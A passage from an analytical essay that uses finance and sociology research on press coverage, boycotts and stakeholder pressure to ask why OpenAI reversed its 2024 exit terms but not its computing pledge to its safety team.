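Organised insiders also belong on the list as an audience, and a particularly effective one, because they learn things early and are hard to replace. They aren't necessary, since neither Anthropic's change nor the GPT-4o rollback is known to have involved an organised campaign by employees. They also don't always push for a correction, and in November 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same power to undo one.

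Control by one decision-maker belongs there too, though with less confidence. A company that could act alone could be fairly sure that a change it chose would happen. The restructuring and the Pentagon contract both needed someone else's agreement, and both ended in compromises that people still argue about. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and amending the contract took only three days, so needing consent doesn't always slow things down. Control is certainly not enough by itself, because OpenAI could have supplied the promised computing power without anyone else's agreement but didn't.

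These cases probably overstate the role of visibility, because only corrections that became known could be included. Suppose a company discovers 120 faults in a year. It fixes 12 of the 20 that become public and 40 of the 100 that stay private. Publicity has moderately raised the chance of a fix, from 40 to 60 percent. An outsider who knows only about the 12 public fixes would conclude that companies never correct anything without publicity, even though 40 of the 52 corrections happened in private.

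Anthropic's case nearly went uncounted in this way. If it did start removing its clauses on 1 June, and Habryka had posted nothing in the following weeks, it might have finished without anyone outside the company learning that there had been anything to correct.

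## Statistical studies of companies that reverse course under pressure

A few corrections that happened to become known can't show how often publicity works. Researchers in finance and sociology have gathered much larger samples of companies under pressure, though from other industries and mostly from before 2006. Their best evidence concerns press coverage of Russian companies.

### Press coverage and Russian shareholders

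A simple comparison of companies with and without press coverage can't show whether coverage causes companies that cheat their shareholders to back down. An especially bad offence may attract reporters, but the company might have backed down even without coverage because its shareholders would have sued. The same problem affects OpenAI's exit terms, which were unusually harsh and also got unusual attention.

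In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) avoided this problem for Russia in the years 1999 to 2002. They asked whether coverage in the British and American press made companies more likely to reverse corporate governance violations. In these violations, those who control a company mistreat its other owners, for instance by issuing cheap new shares to insiders.

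Their method relied on the Hermitage Fund, an investment fund that deliberately used press coverage to put pressure on companies in Russia after 1998. When a company cheated its shareholders, Hermitage had much more reason to get the story into the newspapers if it owned part of that company than if it didn't, even when the violations were equally bad. Its holdings therefore raised the coverage of some violations for reasons largely unrelated to how serious they were, which made the holdings what statisticians call an *instrument*.

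In a hypothetical example, 100 violations occur at companies Hermitage owned shares in and 100 at companies it didn't. Violations in the first group get an average of five articles each, and those in the second get one. Companies reverse 40 percent of the violations in the first group and 20 percent in the second. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the four extra articles per violation raise the reversal rate by 20 percentage points, or five points per article.

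In a post with the same title as the paper, Zingales wrote that one more article in the Financial Times or The Wall Street Journal raised the probability of a reversal by five percentage points. Dyck and colleagues sensibly used Hermitage's holdings at the beginning of the period, because the fund might later have bought shares in companies it expected to reform.

The method's weak point is its assumption that Hermitage's ownership affects reversals only through the press. A fund that owns shares can also sue, vote against the managers or complain to a regulator. If Hermitage did more of this at the companies it owned, the estimate attributes some of the effect of that pressure to press coverage. The study is still much stronger evidence than the timing of one company's concessions, since it at least addresses the possibility that the worst offences get both the most coverage and the most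 reversals.

The figure should not be applied to OpenAI. It can only describe the effect of an extra article at roughly the level of coverage that Russian companies got, because otherwise twenty articles would add 100 percentage points and guarantee a reversal. The readers were also different. The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal reach foreign investors, whose money a Russian company might want, while the readers who mattered most to OpenAI in May 2024 were probably its own engineers.

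Another of the paper's findings applies better to OpenAI. Zingales reported that coverage depends partly on how interesting a story is and partly on lobbying by people who want it published. OpenAI announced no change after Kokotajlo's forum comments until a reporter took up the same complaint and pursued the company.

The other finding is that coverage works only when the behaviour violates widely accepted norms. OpenAI's threat clearly did, because almost everyone thinks a company shouldn't take back pay that someone has already earned. The pledge of a fifth of the company's computing power is a less clear case. Most people think promises should be kept, but hardly anyone has a view on how many chips a safety team should get. This gives a reason other than cost for why the company corrected one and not the other. It also means the visibility explanation is incomplete, because outsiders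 need to see the fault and agree that it is one.

The effect of press coverage on companies may differ between post-Soviet Russia and California. *Cross-Country Variation in the Effectiveness of the Media's Corporate Governance Role*, Kim's doctoral dissertation, compared countries by whether bad press led companies to abandon acquisitions that would have destroyed value. Coverage had more effect in countries with more social trust or more concern for shareholders' wealth, but the effect did not vary directly with press freedom. Concern for shareholders is not weak in the United States, so the effect there could be as large as in Russia or larger. But Kim studied takeovers, and a norm against wasting shareholders' money may not help a former employee who wants to criticise a safety test.

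### Which boycotted companies gave way

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied whether companies conceded to boycotters' demands, using boycotts that major national newspapers in the United States reported between 1990 and 2005. King expected boycotts to work mainly by using press coverage to threaten a company's resources, including its reputation. He also expected companies to be more vulnerable if their sales or reputation had recently declined.

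Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got heavy media coverage, and the effect was larger for those whose reputation had already fallen. To illustrate with invented numbers, heavy coverage might raise the chance of a concession from 20 to 30 percent for a company with a steady reputation, but from 25 to 50 percent for one whose reputation had fallen.

Published accounts differ on how many companies conceded. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes a summary from King's business school, according to which 53 of 144 firms (37 percent) did. The researcher's profile, Scholars Strategy Network's *Brayden King*, gives 25 percent for the same paper. The lower figure may come from a later study of 133 boycotts against 177 firms, for which Kellogg School of Management also reports about 25 percent. On either figure, most companies that faced a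 nationally reported boycott did not concede, so publicity would not normally be enough to produce a reversal like OpenAI's.

The boycotters seem to have put pressure on companies mainly by embarrassing them. According to Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers*, King found that boycotters gain influence by making negative claims about a company, and that companies struggling to keep a good reputation give in to prevent further damage. This fits May 2024 fairly well, since the exit terms could hurt OpenAI even if nobody canceled a ChatGPT subscription.

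The later study, King (2011), looked at share prices and media attention instead of concessions, and found that continuing coverage worsened the market disruption. The Kellogg School of Management puts the average fall at 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott lasted. For a company worth $86 billion, that would be about $600 million a day, more than twenty times the $27 million the hypothetical company gave up by dropping its threat. But OpenAI had no daily share price to fall, and investors can recover such losses once coverage fades. The comparison suggests only that a few days of bad press can easily cost more than a modest concession.

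A boycotted company can also respond without conceding, by making what McDonnell and King call "prosocial claims", which advertise its good values without mentioning the complaint. A clothing company accused of using sweatshops might announce a gift to a children's hospital. According to a Scholars Strategy Network summary, McDonnell and King found that companies make more of these claims after a boycott, especially if they have a good reputation to protect. Jason Kwon's reply to the senators about computing power was closer to a prosocial claim than to a concession, since he affirmed OpenAI's commitment to safety research without saying how much of the promised computing power the team had received.

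OpenAI therefore made concessions on its exit terms but offered only general assurances on its computing pledge, within the same few months and with the same reputation. Predictors that describe the company, such as a recent fall in its reputation, can't explain that difference, so we need predictors that describe the demand.

### Who is asking, and for what

Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, studied how companies respond to groups, such as environmental campaigners, that have no contract with a company but want to change what it does. An earlier theory held that managers attend to groups they perceive as having power (the ability to harm the company), legitimacy (people regard the demand as proper) and urgency (the demand can't wait). Eesley and Lenox instead judged a group's importance by what the company did in response, because managers' perceptions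 are hard to observe. They also argued that the three qualities depend on the particular combination of group, request and company, so the same campaigners might have a strong case against one factory and a weak one against another.

They tested this on more than 600 actions by such groups. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* summarises research that reached a similar conclusion. Companies responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests on issues the public seemed to consider legitimate. They were also more likely to agree when a group targeted several companies at once, perhaps because none then had to fear falling behind its competitors.

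The framework separates the two demands made of OpenAI quite well. Former employees wanted to keep what they had earned, a demand the public could understand in one sentence. It was urgent for anyone who had just resigned, because the 60-day deadline was already running. The computing pledge was vaguer and had no comparable deadline.

The framework explains power less well because it was built for outsiders. It leaves out OpenAI's current staff, probably the most important source of pressure, because they had contracts with the company and so were not secondary stakeholders. The boycott research explains power a little better. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* notes that a media spectacle can damage a company's internal culture and recruitment as well as its reputation, and can attract officials, who are less lenient towards companies already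 in trouble. OpenAI experienced this kind of damage within days and heard from five senators two months later.

### The predictors in May 2024

| What made concession more likely elsewhere | OpenAI in May 2024 | Favoured concession? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy press coverage | Two Vox reports in five days, and many stories that followed them | Yes |
| Breach of a widely shared norm | A threat to pay that people had already earned | Yes, strongly |
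| A recent fall in reputation | The board crisis, two prominent resignations and a dispute with an actress | Probably |
| A recent fall in sales | No sign of one | No |
| Well-organised protesters | Former staff who had promised not to discuss the terms, even with each other | No |
| A group with large financial assets | None | No |
| Several companies under pressure at once | Only OpenAI | No |

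The reputation entry is uncertain because OpenAI's leaders had lost some trust, but investors had just valued the company at $86 billion. In the 2011 study, King measured reputation by a company's place on Fortune magazine's list of most admired companies, and such a measure might not have reflected the loss of trust at all.

Organisation deserves more weight than one row in a table suggests. Kellogg Insight reports King's view that it tends to separate effective boycotts from less effective ones. By that standard, OpenAI's critics should have struggled, since the exit agreement had made organising almost impossible. Vox did much of the work an organisation would normally do by finding the people concerned, comparing their documents and putting their questions to the company. The rest then came from OpenAI's workplace, where staff already shared a building and message channels.

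The last row may help explain why Anthropic dropped most of its own non-disparagement terms after far less publicity, since a competitor had already faced the same demand. However, one company is very little evidence for a statistical pattern.

Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, distinguish two routes by which activists put pressure on a company. Protests and boycotts are associated with media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes are associated with the risk investors perceive. The pressure over OpenAI's exit terms took the first route. Opponents of its restructuring used both, and the attorneys general probably mattered most. This is consistent with the idea that embarrassment is enough to win small concessions but larger ones require a financial threat. The study doesn't test that idea, because it measured media attention and perceived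 risk rather than what companies conceded.

King has since become less sure that companies should give way at all. In comments published by Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, he suggested that with so many boycotts competing for attention, a target might do better to "wait it out". Politics has also changed boycotts since 2005. *From Consumers to Culture Wars* (Paniz, 2026) describes government leaders and corporate moguls endorsing them on social media. OpenAI could perhaps have waited out the newspaper coverage in 2024, but waiting out its staff would have been much harder because they had a personal reason to remember the exit terms.

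### What these samples can't test

The research gives good support to the weak version of the visibility claim, that publicity makes a correction more likely. The Russian study is the most important evidence because of its method. In King's study, worse conduct may have caused both more coverage and more concessions.

King's study can't test the strong claim that companies correct nothing without publicity, because every boycott in the sample had already appeared in a national newspaper. It compares companies that got a lot of attention with companies that got less. The companies were also large and publicly traded, according to NewsOne, whereas OpenAI in 2024 was private and answered to a non-profit board.

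It is also unclear what counts as a concession. Reason describes the successful boycotts as those that got "some sort of concession", which is a broad standard. OpenAI met it on 17 May, although its first promise did nothing for people who had already signed. A researcher working from newspapers would have recorded a success five days before OpenAI promised to release the signers, and might have recorded the same success if OpenAI had never made that second promise. An announcement and a completed correction can look identical in a newspaper archive, so a rate of 25 or 37 percent probably overstates how often boycotters got what they asked for.

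The studies address only half of the low-cost claim. King's threats to sales and reputation concern what a company could lose by refusing, and the results suggest that companies respond to them. But the main predictors don't include how much the company would lose by agreeing. NewsOne gives the example of Toyota, which cancelled some advertisements after Jesse Jackson's organisation accused it of reinforcing negative stereotypes and threatened a boycott. Toyota also extended its relationships with minority-owned businesses. Dropping an advertisement is a small sacrifice for a carmaker. If most successful boycotts asked for things like that, King's results would show when companies make low-cost corrections, but very little about expensive ones. To find out, someone would have to estimate what each demand would have cost the company, without looking at whether it had agreed.

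These studies provide no evidence for the no-diffusion claim, because none of the researchers measured whether the thing in dispute had spread to people who could refuse to give it back. Typically it hadn't. Toyota, for example, could stop running its advertisements at any time. A proper test would need a sample of attempted recalls, including leaked model weights and other files that companies tried to withdraw after strangers had copied them. Researchers would have to record how many copies were in circulation when the company acted and whether their holders wanted to keep them.
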